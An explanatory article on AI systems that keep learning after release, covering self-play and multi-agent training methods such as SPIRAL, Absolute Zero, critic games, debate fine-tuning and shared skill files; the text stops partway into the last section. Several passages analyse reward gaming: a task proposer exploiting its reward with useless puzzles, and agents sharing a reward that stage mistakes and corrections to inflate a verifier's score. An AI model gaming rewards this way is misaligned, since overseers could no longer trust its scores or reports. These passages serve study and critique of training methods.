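# AI systems that keep learning after release: training through interaction with other agents, and the safety risks

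## What does it mean for an AI system to keep learning after release?

Continual learning means that an AI system keeps changing in lasting ways while in use, ideally without losing abilities it already had. Unlike people, most AI models do not learn this way. A company finishes training a model before releasing it, and the model then stays the same however many people talk to it. Researchers are now working on systems that keep learning after release. Such a system learns partly from interacting with other agents, which may be copies of the same model, different models, or the system's users.

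### How a model learns, and when it stops

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, consists of a very large number of simple, connected units. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps until the network's outputs are close to what its developers want. What the model can do at any moment depends on its weights at that moment. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, which they can test, release or return to later.

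Developers train large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in two broad stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's weights so that it gets better at predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection of human writing. Much of the second stage is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score is called the reward. RL shapes the model's policy, which is the rule, encoded in its weights, for choosing its next output or action.

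Ordinary use does not train the model. A user's message goes into the context window, the text that the model can use at one time, and the model computes a reply from that text and its weights. Each exchange is a turn, and the turns that share one context window make up a session. Many products also add software that gives the model tools (a web search, a code editor, a shop's order database) and somewhere to keep notes. Such a system, which takes actions in an environment, is called an agent.

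Developers usually train a model, fix its weights, test that fixed version with standard sets of questions and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, and then deploy it. The test results apply to every user because every user gets the same version. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, a May 2026 preprint by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, makes explicit the assumption that the same input yields the same probability distribution of outputs for all users and at all times.

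A chatbot may bring up something its user mentioned last month without any change to the model's weights, because the software around the model saved the remark in a database and put it back into the context window. Praising a good answer doesn't change the weights either. *Teaching AI to learn*, a January 2026 overview from Transformer, describes fixed weights as a protection, given how limited the models are. It warns that if every user's feedback changed the weights, malicious users could easily push a model towards racism, and even well-meaning users would, with enough updates, erode its original training.

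### What counts as continual learning

In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, Subramani and Arike define a continual learner as an agent that undergoes persistent updates during deployment. Whether an agent meets this definition is more or less a yes-or-no question, but its effectiveness is a matter of degree. They call a continual learner effective to the extent that it updates constantly, gains useful knowledge and abilities efficiently from those updates, and avoids catastrophic forgetting, the abrupt loss of earlier abilities when a network is trained on something new.

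The conditions exclude a model that its maker retrains and re-releases twice a year, because it does not update constantly. Pacchiardi and colleagues likewise exclude new versions and one-off fine-tuning (extra training of a finished model on narrower data, at a user's request), because neither is continuous or autonomous. A system that needs ten thousand examples to learn what a new employee learns from one remark is not efficient enough. An assistant that learns this year's tax rules but loses its French has forgotten, because new learning has overwritten old. A model that starts afresh after each session has a different problem, a lack of persistence. Its updates disappear when the session ends, but nothing has overwritten them.

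Five parts of an agent can receive lasting updates:

- the weights;
- the context window, if it runs long enough to span many tasks;
- the memory, an outside store of text or of numerical data that the model can read;
- the scaffold, the program around the model that decides when to call it and what to do with its output;
- the tools.

Weak forms of learning after release are already in everyday use. Coding agents read instruction files and skill files, which are written procedures that a user or the agent itself can revise after a job goes badly. People disagree about whether such text can capture everything worth learning. Subramani and Arike think some of it will probably require weight updates, because language models perform poorly when the context window contains a lot of interrelated material.

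### One assistant at three levels

Pacchiardi and colleagues classify continual learning by where the system keeps what it learns. In-context learning keeps it only for the current session. Storage-based learning writes it to an external store that later sessions can read. Parameter-based learning changes the system's own parameters, which usually means the weights, though their definition also includes changes to how an agent's parts fit together.

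The same notation describes all of them. Let z be the system's state, meaning everything carried over from the past that can affect what it does next. When an input x arrives, the system draws its output from p(· | z, x), the probability distribution over possible outputs given z and x. An update rule then changes z based on the input, the output and any feedback. If the system doesn't learn at all, the rule leaves z at its starting value, so the output distribution depends only on x. Otherwise, the same question can have different output distributions on Monday and Friday because z has changed in between.

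In an invented example, a customer tells a broadband company's customer-service assistant that her router loses its connection every evening. The assistant suggests a restart, but she has already tried that twice. After some back and forth, it turns out that this router model needs a different radio channel.

If the assistant has only in-context learning, z is the conversation so far. The assistant stops suggesting restarts for the rest of the session and takes the channel setting into account. When she closes the chat, z returns to its starting value, so if she comes back the next day with the same fault, the assistant suggests a restart again.

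With storage-based learning, z also includes whatever the assistant has written down. It might add a line to her customer record, and a note to the skill file on connection faults to check the channel first for this router. The weights don't change. A supervisor can read the note and delete it, which restores the old behaviour. Other customers benefit only if the company keeps one store for everybody rather than one for each customer.

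With parameter-based learning, z includes the weights. Suppose that each week the company runs a round of RL on the assistant's conversations, giving a high reward to those that ended with a working connection. After enough rounds, the assistant brings up the channel unprompted, with no note in any file. The lesson isn't stored in a line of text that someone could read or delete, so the company can only train the model further or return to an earlier checkpoint, which also discards everything else learned since. The same training may also have changed how the assistant handles complaints about bills.

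Real systems can combine all of this, and initially identical copies become different as they deal with different customers. The assistant's outputs also affect its later inputs, since customers react to what it tells them. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that testers should study how a system's behaviour changes over time rather than how it behaves at a single moment.

The definitions are not fully consistent. Pacchiardi and colleagues count an adaptation that vanishes at the end of a session as continual learning, though it is hardly persistent. Subramani and Arike treat persistence as a spectrum, so a context that lasts through months of work would qualify, though as a weaker form than a change to the weights. The choice of definition affects how close the technology seems. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the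 field now largely frames continual learning as a problem of managing context, and on that framing it has partly arrived.

### How much it matters, and how hard it is

Developers want AI systems to keep learning after release because facts go out of date, and retraining a large model on the old and new data together is slow and expensive. Customers also have preferences and in-house ways of working that no general training set contains. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, and Khurram Javed argue more generally in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* that the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's picture of it can only be approximate, so the agent has to keep revising it.

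The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel set off much of the recent argument with an essay of 2 June 2025. Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small language-model tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help draft essays for his show. He rated the models five out of ten at this work, but was bothered more that they never improved. A human editor who starts at that level gets better by noticing mistakes and learning the boss's taste, while a model stays where it was on the first day. He called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared it to teaching the saxophone by giving each pupil one attempt, then sending them away and having the next pupil read notes on what went wrong before trying cold. Nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became. He granted that models do pick up his style in the middle of a session, but they lose that understanding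 when the session ends. He put even odds on AI learning on the job as well as a human, across white-collar work, by 2032.

One commenter on the essay, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, objected to the date and put even odds on the end of 2028, arguing that AI systems will by then be speeding up AI research. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the essay but not with its suggestion that RL differs in kind from the way people learn. He suggested that people at work mostly notice that something went well or badly and adjust, which is fairly similar to RL. He thought current models do this worse because they judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each example, but that both are differences of degree and are already shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was the main obstacle for most useful tasks.

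Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, answered Patel's point in a podcast interview of 30 July 2025, transcribed by The Singju Post. He said continual learning might not be needed, because ten million Nobel laureates who could never read a new textbook would still produce many breakthroughs in biology. He said it might also be easier than people think. Reasoning had looked like a fundamental obstacle two years earlier, but RL had overcome it, and he saw "maybe some evidence" that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems".

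Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, agreed with Patel about the importance of continual learning on the Dwarkesh Podcast on 25 November 2025. He said that humans know rather little and rely on continual learning instead. He would like to build a system that resembles a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a brilliant and eager student who goes on to become a programmer or a doctor. Its release would start a period of trial and error. He estimated that a system that learns as well as a person is 5 to 20 years away.

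The forecasts then drew further apart. In December 2025, Patel wrote on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that laboratories would probably release something called continual learning in 2026. He thought this would be progress, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. Transformer reported in January 2026 that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted the problem would be solved "in a satisfying way" that year. The same overview quotes two writers on AI, Nathan Lambert and Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought the problem was overrated. Lambert expected that scaling up existing systems would be enough to produce something indistinguishable from human learning.

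Amodei and Patel debated this in person in February 2026, again on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Amodei described in-context learning as on-the-job learning that is "a little weaker and a little short term". A context window of a million tokens (a token is a word or part of one) holds what a person would need days or weeks to read. In his experience, users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at the company for a year, because it reads into its context the whole codebase, which a new engineer would take six months to absorb. Patel replied that programming is a special case, since a codebase is already a written memory of the work, and that models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei called the second point an engineering problem. He saw a "good chance" of solving continual learning itself within a year or two. Asked when an AI video editor would match a human one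 after six months in the job, he guessed one to three years, at about even odds. Patel's estimate for roughly the same ability was 2032.

None of these claims rests on measurement. Patel was generalising from his own production work, and Amodei and Douglas work for a company that sells the models. Patel's ratings give some support to both sides. He gave models five out of ten for his tasks as a whole in June 2025 and about seven for picking clips by February 2026, but the gain came from newer releases, not from anything a model had learned while working for him. The disagreement is also partly about which question to ask. Amodei asks whether AI can transform the economy without continual learning, while Patel asks whether it can fill a whole job as a person does, and the answer could be yes to one and no to the other. They do disagree directly about how much of what a worker learns can be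 put into text. If nearly all of it can, longer contexts and better notes will mostly be enough, but if much of it must be learned by practice, like playing the saxophone, the model's weights will have to change.

### Why learn from other agents?

A system that learns in use needs material to learn from, and human-made material is limited. Patel's essay gives the example of operating a computer through its screen, for which no large body of recorded human work exists. Other agents can provide some of the missing material. They can set problems that no person has written down. They can also act as opponents, and a copy of the learner stays evenly matched with it as both improve, so the contest is neither too hard nor too easy. Agents can also give feedback by checking answers or looking for flaws in arguments, as much as the available computing power allows.

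Sutskever said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that self-play, in which a model trains against copies of itself, appealed to him because it offered a way to make models using only computing power, without data. But he said that agents that only compete get better at negotiation, conflict and strategy, and at little else. He saw the idea surviving in set-ups where one model is rewarded for finding mistakes in another's work.

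Patel is drawn to a different possibility, in which copies of a model do different jobs and pool what they learn, as people cannot, until one model can do every job in the economy. It is uncertain how much each copy would add. Sutskever said that language models from different companies are so alike because they pretrain on the same data, and that he would expect diminishing returns from working alongside copies of himself.

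## How can a model be trained by playing and working with other agents?

Self-play began with board games, long before language models. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of who would win towards its new one, and at the end of the game it adjusted its last estimate towards the actual result. After more than a million games, it played nearly as well as the best humans. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started with random moves and learned Go from the rules alone. After three days and almost five million games against itself, it won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

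An opponent that improves along with the learner provides an automatic curriculum, meaning that the games get harder as the learner gets better, without anyone having to design them. A beginner playing a grandmaster loses whatever it tries, so every line of play earns the same reward and reinforcement learning can't distinguish better play from worse. A player that always wins has the same problem. If p is the chance of winning, the variance of a win-or-lose result is p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1 and largest when p is one half. When the learner plays a copy of itself, its chance of winning stays near one half, so small improvements in its play change the result often enough for training to detect them.

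### Strategies that go round in circles

A model that trains against its latest copy can learn to beat that copy without getting stronger overall. Suppose the first version of a program always plays rock. The second learns to play paper, the third scissors, and the fourth rock again. Each new version beats the one before it in every game, but the fourth is no stronger than the first.

Larger games contain similar loops. StarCraft II is a war game in which players can't see most of what their opponents are doing. An early attack tends to beat investing in the economy, a solid defence beats the early attack, and investing beats the defence.

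The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. Suppose each player in rock-paper-scissors responds to the average of all the other's past moves instead of just the latest one. Both end up playing each option about a third of the time, which no opponent can exploit. DeepMind used a more elaborate version of this idea for AlphaStar, its 2019 StarCraft II system. AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games and then trained in a league. Saved copies of earlier agents stayed in the league as opponents, and some agents were trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. The main agents therefore had to play well against the whole league. AlphaStar eventually ranked above 99.8% of active human players on the game's official server.

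### One model on both sides of the table

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, applied self-play to language models. They were not trying to produce a good games player. They wanted to know whether competition in simple games improves a model's reasoning on mathematics and science questions that never appear in the training. They used three games:

- noughts and crosses (TicTacToe);
- Kuhn Poker, which has only a jack, a queen and a king, so that each player holds one card and the third stays hidden;
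- Simple Negotiation, in which two players trade wheat, wood, sheep, brick and gold that they value differently.

The same model plays both sides of a game, and the prompt specifies which player it is. On each turn, the model writes out some reasoning followed by a move. Software extracts the move, updates the game and passes the turn to the other side. Rewards are given only when the game ends, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both in a draw. Each finished game provides training data from both sides.

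The training uses a policy gradient. The gradient of a quantity is the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity rises fastest. Write π(y | s, p, G) for the probability that the model gives reply y in state s when it plays role p in game G, and R for that role's final reward. The update follows the average, over many games, of

R · ∇ log π(y | s, p, G),

added up over all the turns that the role took. The second factor is the direction that makes the reply more likely. After a win, R is +1 and every reply the winner gave becomes a little more likely. After a loss, R is −1 and the loser's replies become less likely. Bad moves in a won game gain too, but over many games they turn up more often in defeats.

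This procedure is noisy, partly because the two roles are not equally easy. In Liu and colleagues' self-play games the first player won 42.7% of the time at the start of training and 62.4% at the end. Winning from the stronger position is weak evidence of good play, while winning from the weaker one is better evidence. Role-conditioned advantage estimation corrects for this. It keeps a running average b of past rewards, the baseline, for each role in each game, and replaces R in the gradient with the advantage A, the amount by which the reward exceeds the baseline:

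b ← αb + (1 − α)R

A = R − b

The decay rate α sets how slowly the baseline moves. Liu and colleagues used 0.95.

Suppose the first player wins 60% of games and loses 40%. Its average reward is 0.6 − 0.4, so its baseline is about +0.2 and the second player's is about −0.2. If the first player wins, its baseline becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.24 and its advantage is 1 − 0.24 = 0.76. If the second player wins, its baseline becomes 0.95 × (−0.2) + 0.05 × 1 = −0.14 and its advantage is 1 − (−0.14) = 1.14. The advantage from the less expected win is therefore 1.5 times as large. For a loss, the advantage is −1.14 for the first player and −0.76 for the second.

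Over many games, these advantages average to zero, since the first player's advantage is 0.76 in 60% of games and −1.14 in the other 40%. A single baseline shared by both roles would have no effect, because the two rewards in each game sum to zero and their average would stay at zero.

Without the role baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, until it produced little more than a bare move such as "bet". Liu and colleagues give different starting points for this collapse, all between 100 and 200 training steps. The model's accuracy in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. With the baselines, reasoning stayed at around 1,300 to 1,500 characters. The game doesn't reward reasoning itself, so a model that gets noisy signals about its moves can stop reasoning without any immediate penalty.

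### What the games taught

Liu and colleagues measured the effect on eight benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Six contain mathematics problems, one contains graduate-level science questions, and one covers many subjects. They also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The table gives the average scores in per cent. In the model names, "4B" means four billion weights, "Base" means the model has only been pretrained, and "Instruct" means it has also been trained to follow instructions.

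| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The result for the smallest Qwen model is solid. Self-play averaged 44.5 across three runs with different random seeds, with a margin of 0.5, while imitation scored 39.7 even with twice as many games to imitate. But the gain for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is only 2.0 points, and imitation did better than self-play on two of the eight benchmarks.

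The choice of opponent made a large difference. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on Kuhn Poker alone, against different opponents. Self-play raised its average score from 34.0 to 43.4. Training against Mistral-Small-3, a fixed model, lowered it to 29.6, and training against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite left it at 33.4. The model's win rate against Gemini did rise from zero to 62.5% by step 384, but it had apparently learned to exploit one opponent's habits, which didn't help with mathematics.

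SPIRAL's self-play model won 50.9% to 52.3% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. Liu and colleagues take the steady win rate as evidence that the challenge keeps pace with the model's ability, but a model cycling through the same strategies could produce the same rate. Kuhn Poker allows such a cycle. Bluffing always works against an opponent who folds to every bet, but if players bluff all the time, calling becomes the better response. Once everybody calls, bluffing stops, and folding to bets makes sense again. SPIRAL has no league of older versions to prevent this.

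Games against an outside opponent are more informative. Against Gemini-2.0-Flash, the model's average win rate rose from 18.2% to 47.1% on the three training games, and from 11.0% to 36.1% on larger versions, such as noughts and crosses on a five-by-five board. Imitation reached only 18.4% on the larger versions. The model therefore improved despite any circling that took place.

To explore why training on poker might help with mathematics, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to look for recurring habits in 290 winning poker games and 46,792 attempts at mathematics problems. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Calculation of expected values appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, as expected, since few mathematics problems call for it. These results fit the idea that habits carry over from games, but they don't prove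 it, because a model that learns to work through cases more carefully for any reason would do so in both games and mathematics.

Ordinary reinforcement learning on 12,000 mathematics problems with known answers raised the same Qwen model's score to 46.0, slightly higher than self-play on games that contained no mathematics. A round of self-play after the mathematics training raised the score only to 47.9. Part of the gain from games may therefore be something that many kinds of training would bring out in a raw pretrained model, such as the habit of working through a problem before answering. But practice in writing out reasoning and moves does not seem to be enough by itself, because the models trained against fixed opponents got the same practice and did not improve.

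### A model that sets its own problems

SPIRAL needs no human-written problems, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs games designed by people. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model write its own exercises. One set of weights again plays two roles, a proposer that invents programming tasks and a solver that attempts them, and reinforcement learning improves both.

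Each task comes from a program, an input and the output that the program produces from it. Take a program that sorts a list of numbers and removes repeats. With the input 3, 1, 3 it returns 1, 3. Zhao and colleagues turn such a triplet into three kinds of exercise:

- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and finds an input that would produce it. Any input that works is correct, so 1, 3 is as good an answer here as 3, 1, 3.
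- In induction, it sees some inputs with their outputs and a short description, and writes the program. Half of the examples stay hidden for the marking, so a program that merely lists the visible answers fails.

A Python interpreter, rather than the proposer, supplies the answers by running each proposed program and recording its output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky software packages or give different results on two runs. It also marks the solver's work. The process can start from a single program that returns its input unchanged.

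The solver receives 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one. It tries each task several times, and the proposer's reward depends on r, the share of attempts that succeed. The proposer earns 0 if r is 0 or 1, because the solver learns nothing from tasks it never or always gets right. Otherwise, the proposer earns 1 − r, so harder tasks earn more. With eight attempts, the proposer earns 0.875 for a task the solver gets right once and 0.125 for one it gets right seven times.

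The formula gives the highest reward for tasks that the solver almost never gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. A proposer could exploit this by writing a program that scrambles its input with pointless arithmetic and returns a single digit. The program would pass every check, and blind guesses would be right about one time in ten. Whenever a guess succeeded, the proposer would usually receive a reward close to 0.9 for a task that teaches nothing useful. The interpreter guarantees that answers are correct, but it doesn't check whether tasks are useful.

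For the updates, Zhao and colleagues keep a separate average for each of the six combinations of role and exercise type. They subtract the average from each reward and divide by the standard deviation. This is close to the role baselines in SPIRAL and has a similar purpose, since a reward of 0.5 means something different for a proposer than for a solver.

Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a programming model, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on a combined average of coding and mathematics benchmarks. The best earlier model in the comparison, trained on 57,000 human-written problems, scored 48.6. Most of the gain came in mathematics, where the average rose from 23.9 to 39.1 although this training used only programs. Models trained on human-written mathematics problems still scored higher in mathematics, with averages of up to 45.8. "Zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the model had already been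 pretrained on a great deal of human code and text.

Larger Qwen coding models gained more, improving by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained much less, rising from 16.0 to 19.2, while ordinary reinforcement learning on human-written mathematics problems raised the same model to 20.5. The Llama model also occasionally wrote reasoning that Zhao and colleagues found worrying enough to call for safety-aware training.

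### Critics that help and critics that mislead

*Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a game of the kind Sutskever had in mind, in which critics challenge another model's work. A prover solves a mathematics problem. If its answer is wrong, a helpful critic points out an error without giving the correct solution. If the answer is right, a misleading critic invents an error. The prover doesn't know which critic it is facing and has to decide whether to change its answer.

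The prover wins by ending with the correct answer, and gets extra credit if it was right from the start. The helpful critic wins if the prover corrects itself, and the misleading critic wins if the prover abandons a correct solution. All three learn from the episodes they win. Wang and colleagues show each critique to the prover several times. They keep a helpful critique if it leads to a correction in more than half of the attempts, and a misleading one if it succeeds in more than three quarters.

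The gains were modest. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 49.4% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, before this training, 49.0% after the first round and 51.7% after the second. Wang and colleagues attribute the later gain to the misleading critic, which had become more convincing and forced the prover to check its reasoning more closely. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct rose from 55.4% to 57.6% after the first round, then slipped to 56.1% after the second.

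The misleading critic exists only to train the prover, but it becomes good at talking others out of correct answers. The game also requires knowing the right answer in advance to decide which critic to send.

### Training on a debate

*Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) trains models without using known correct answers. It uses six copies of a model, three as generators and three as critics. Each generator answers a question on its own. Each critic then reads a summary of the other agents' answers and writes a revised answer. A majority vote over the final answers decides the result.

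The vote also determines which text the agents train on. Each generator trains on its own first answers that agree with the vote, and each critic trains on its own debates that ended in agreement with the vote. A separate weight controls how many of the critics' examples began with a different answer, so that critics practise changing an answer as well as keeping one. This is fine-tuning on selected text, not reinforcement learning, though the selection has a similar effect. The updated agents then debate again to produce training data for the next round.

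Each copy trains only on its own writing, so the copies become more different from one another, which Subramaniam and colleagues consider the main benefit. When they trained a single model on the results of debates, its accuracy peaked after one round and then fell as its answers narrowed to a small range. The separately trained copies kept improving for five rounds, and one copy's answers became steadily less predictable to another.

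They tested this on problems from the three easier levels of MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and used 500 problems for training. Microsoft's Phi-3 answered 45.6% correctly on its own, and three untrained copies in debate answered 53.4% correctly. This rose to 58.8% after one round of training and 66.0% after five. Mistral 7B answered 16.6% correctly on its own, 18.2% in debate without training, 22.5% after one round and 28.2% after five.

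Much of the improvement over a single model comes from the debate, which uses extra computing power for every question. After one round, several copies of a single trained Phi-3 model in debate scored 56.8%, only two points below the specialised agents, and the standard error of each figure is about 2.2 points. The evidence for using separate agents therefore comes from the later rounds. Using them also requires a developer to train and run several models. Answering the test questions took 12 to 24 hours on several high-end graphics processors.

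The vote can be wrong, and then the agents train on a shared mistake. Mistral's debates reached the right answer on only 18.2% of the test problems, so most of its voted answers on similar training problems were probably wrong too. The examples that survived selection may have been correct more often, if agents agree more easily on correct answers than on incorrect ones. Even so, Mistral may have learned something other than correct solutions from many of them, perhaps how to set out an answer clearly or finish a calculation.

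### Joint rewards and private conventions

*MAPoRL* (Park, Han and Guo, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train several models to work together. The models first answer separately, then discuss the problem over several turns. A verifier scores both the final answer and the discussion, with extra credit for arguments that correct or persuade, and this score is the reward for the joint training. In the experiments, training each model on its own was not enough to produce good collaboration. Training them together improved collaboration, even on subjects that the training had not covered.

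Joint rewards create problems that a zero-sum game avoids. In SPIRAL, one side can't gain unless the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Partners who share a reward can both gain from anything that raises the verifier's score. If the verifier scores confident arguments or visible changes of mind too highly, the agents can learn to stage them. For example, one agent might make an error on purpose so that another can correct it. An agent that contributes nothing also earns the full reward when its partners succeed, unless the training method measures each agent's contribution. Checking the final answer with a program limits the damage, but only for tasks whose answers a program can check.

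Partners can also develop private conventions that may not work with new partners. In a two-player zero-sum game, an optimal strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent, including one it has never met. There is no such guarantee in cooperation. For example, driving on the left works as well as driving on the right, but only if both drivers follow the same rule.

Researchers know this problem well from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and can give only a few hints. Agents that train together can learn to treat a hint about red as meaning "play your newest card". They score very well with each other but often badly with agents from a separate training run, which have learned a different code. One remedy, called other-play, randomly relabels interchangeable features such as the colours during training, so agents can't develop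 a code that depends on a particular colour.

Language models start with a shared human language, so they should have less need for arbitrary codes. Long joint training could still give certain phrases a special meaning between partners, for example that a question is settled. Researchers can check for this by pairing agents from separate training runs and measuring how much their performance drops. Park and colleagues report success on new subjects, but that tests unfamiliar problems with familiar partners. An agent that will work with people or other companies' agents should also be tested on familiar problems with unfamiliar partners.

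### From small models to frontier ones

All these experiments used models of at most 14 billion weights, except one in which Subramaniam and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. It is uncertain whether the methods would help the most capable models. Zhao and colleagues found larger gains in larger Qwen models, which suggests that size helps. But this result comes from three models in one family, and their scores before training hardly differed, at 35.0, 40.2 and 40.1. The larger models may have had more unused ability for the training to bring out.

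How much a model gains from this kind of training seems to depend more on what it has already learned than on its size. In SPIRAL, the raw Qwen models gained about 10 points, while models that had already had further training gained between 1 and 2, such as Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which went from 74.1 to 75.9. Octothinker-8B-Base, a relative of Llama whose developers had prepared it for reinforcement learning, gained 8.0 points, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 2.0. Frontier models have already been through large amounts of reinforcement learning, so they resemble the models that gained least. But a small gain on a test that a model already nearly passes is weak evidence of how it would do with harder games or harder self-made problems. Liu and colleagues note that their games are very simple and that progress began to level off with longer training.

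It is also unclear how far the methods apply outside mathematics and code. Jiang (2026), in *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents*, points out that researchers design and test each method within one kind of task. Majority voting works for mathematics because two answers are either the same or different, but it has no counterpart for a robot arm, which can pick up a cup in countless ways. Jiang also finds too few comparisons that give the self-improving system and an ordinary one the same budget. That criticism applies especially to debate, where several agents use several times the computing power of one. Nobody has yet tested Jiang's predictions about which methods would transfer.

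### Training before release and learning in use

These systems learned from other agents before anyone used them. After each training run, the researchers tested the resulting weights without changing them further. None of these models is a continual learner by Subramani and Arike's definition.

The term "online" can obscure whether a model learns after release. Liu and colleagues call their training "fully online", meaning that the model learns from games it has just played rather than from a stored collection. Park and Kwon (2026), in *Multi²*, likewise describe an agent that continues to improve through online interaction. Their system has a planner, which learns to set goals by imitating examples, and an executor, which learns to carry them out through reinforcement learning. The interaction takes place in simulated environments such as ScienceWorld, a text-based game about school science,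 and the planner doesn't change while the executor learns. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, make a more useful distinction between methods that improve a model's own abilities through data and training and agents that adapt over time through memory, tools and feedback from their surroundings.

Nothing technical prevents self-play from continuing after release. Zhao and colleagues' cycle of proposing and solving can in principle repeat forever, and a company could run it every night on a model that its customers use during the day. This would be expensive, since one SPIRAL run on a model with four billion weights took about 25 hours on eight Nvidia H100 processors.

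Choosing a reward is a bigger difficulty. A poker game has a winner and a program can be run to check its output, but a broadband company has no similar automatic way to check whether its assistant gave good advice. The company could have one copy of the model play the customers, but the assistant would then learn to satisfy simulated customers, who may differ from real ones. If the two copies trained together on a shared reward, they could also develop conventions that no real customer follows.

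## Can deployed agents learn from one another's discoveries?

Deployed agents can also learn from one another by sharing text, without changing their weights. The broadband company's assistants would do this if they all read the same skill file.

Agents that share files will repeat less work, but they may not become better at their tasks than the same number of agents learning alone with the same computing power.

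### From many users' sessions to one revised skill

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, built a sharing system for OpenClaw, software that runs a personal AI assistant. The users never deal with one another and their agents don't coordinate. All the agents draw on one collection of skills, which a central program revises in a daily cycle:

1. During the day, SkillClaw records each session in full, including the user's request, every tool call, every result or error, and the final reply. The reply alone would not be enough, because a wrongly formatted argument or a skipped check usually shows up only in the steps before it.
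2. It sorts the sessions by the skills that the agents used, and puts those that used no skill in a separate group.
3. A language model, the evolver, reads all the sessions for one skill, successes and failures together. It then edits the skill, writes a new one or leaves things alone. The successes indicate which parts of the skill to keep and the failures which parts to correct. In the sessions without a skill, the evolver looks for procedures worth writing down.
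4. At night, idle user machines run the old and new versions on relevant tasks from that day, and the model compares the outcomes. The new version goes into the collection only if it does better.
5. The next morning, every agent receives the updated collection.

Pooling users' sessions matters most in the third step. When the same skill works for one user and fails for another, comparing their sessions helps show where the skill breaks. One user rarely produces enough sessions to distinguish a general fix from one that works only on that user's machine.

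In one example, an agent had to search many messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, for everything its user needed to do. It fetched every message in full and found the right port for the service by trial and error. The revised skill includes the port and an instruction to scan previews before opening any messages.

Ma and colleagues tested SkillClaw in a simulated deployment with eight users over six days. The tasks came from WildClawBench, a set of 60 long tasks for agents, and the model Qwen3-Max did all the work, including revising and judging. The table gives percentage scores for the four kinds of task they report.

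| Kind of task | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 4 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0 | 60.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7 | 30.0 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| Creative work | 11.6 | 21.8 | 21.8 | 21.8 |
| Safety | 24.0 | 24.0 | 24.0 | 32.0 |

Some of these gains came without a new skill. The search score rose from 30.0% to 34.6% after a night for which the log lists only a retest of the existing collection, which happened to score higher. The entire safety gain followed a similar retest, after three nights of accepted revisions had left the score at 24%. Chance variation probably explains part of the improvement. The scores are for the best collection found so far, so a lucky run can raise them but an unlucky one can't lower them.

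Shared skills seem best at supplying facts about a particular working environment that no model could have known, which would explain the early gains. The only accepted revision for creative tasks was an instruction to check that input files and folders were in order before starting. In a smaller test with three custom requests, one round of revision raised the score for saving a report from 28.3% to 100%, because the agent had lacked details such as the right location and format. The score for working out deadlines, which takes more judgement, rose only from 41.1% to 48.0%.

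### Sharing lessons without sharing records

SkillClaw uploads whole sessions, which a hospital or a bank may not be able to allow. *FedSkillGit* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds on federated learning, in which several data owners train one model together while each keeps its data on its own systems. In FedSkillGit, the owners jointly improve a skill file instead of a model.

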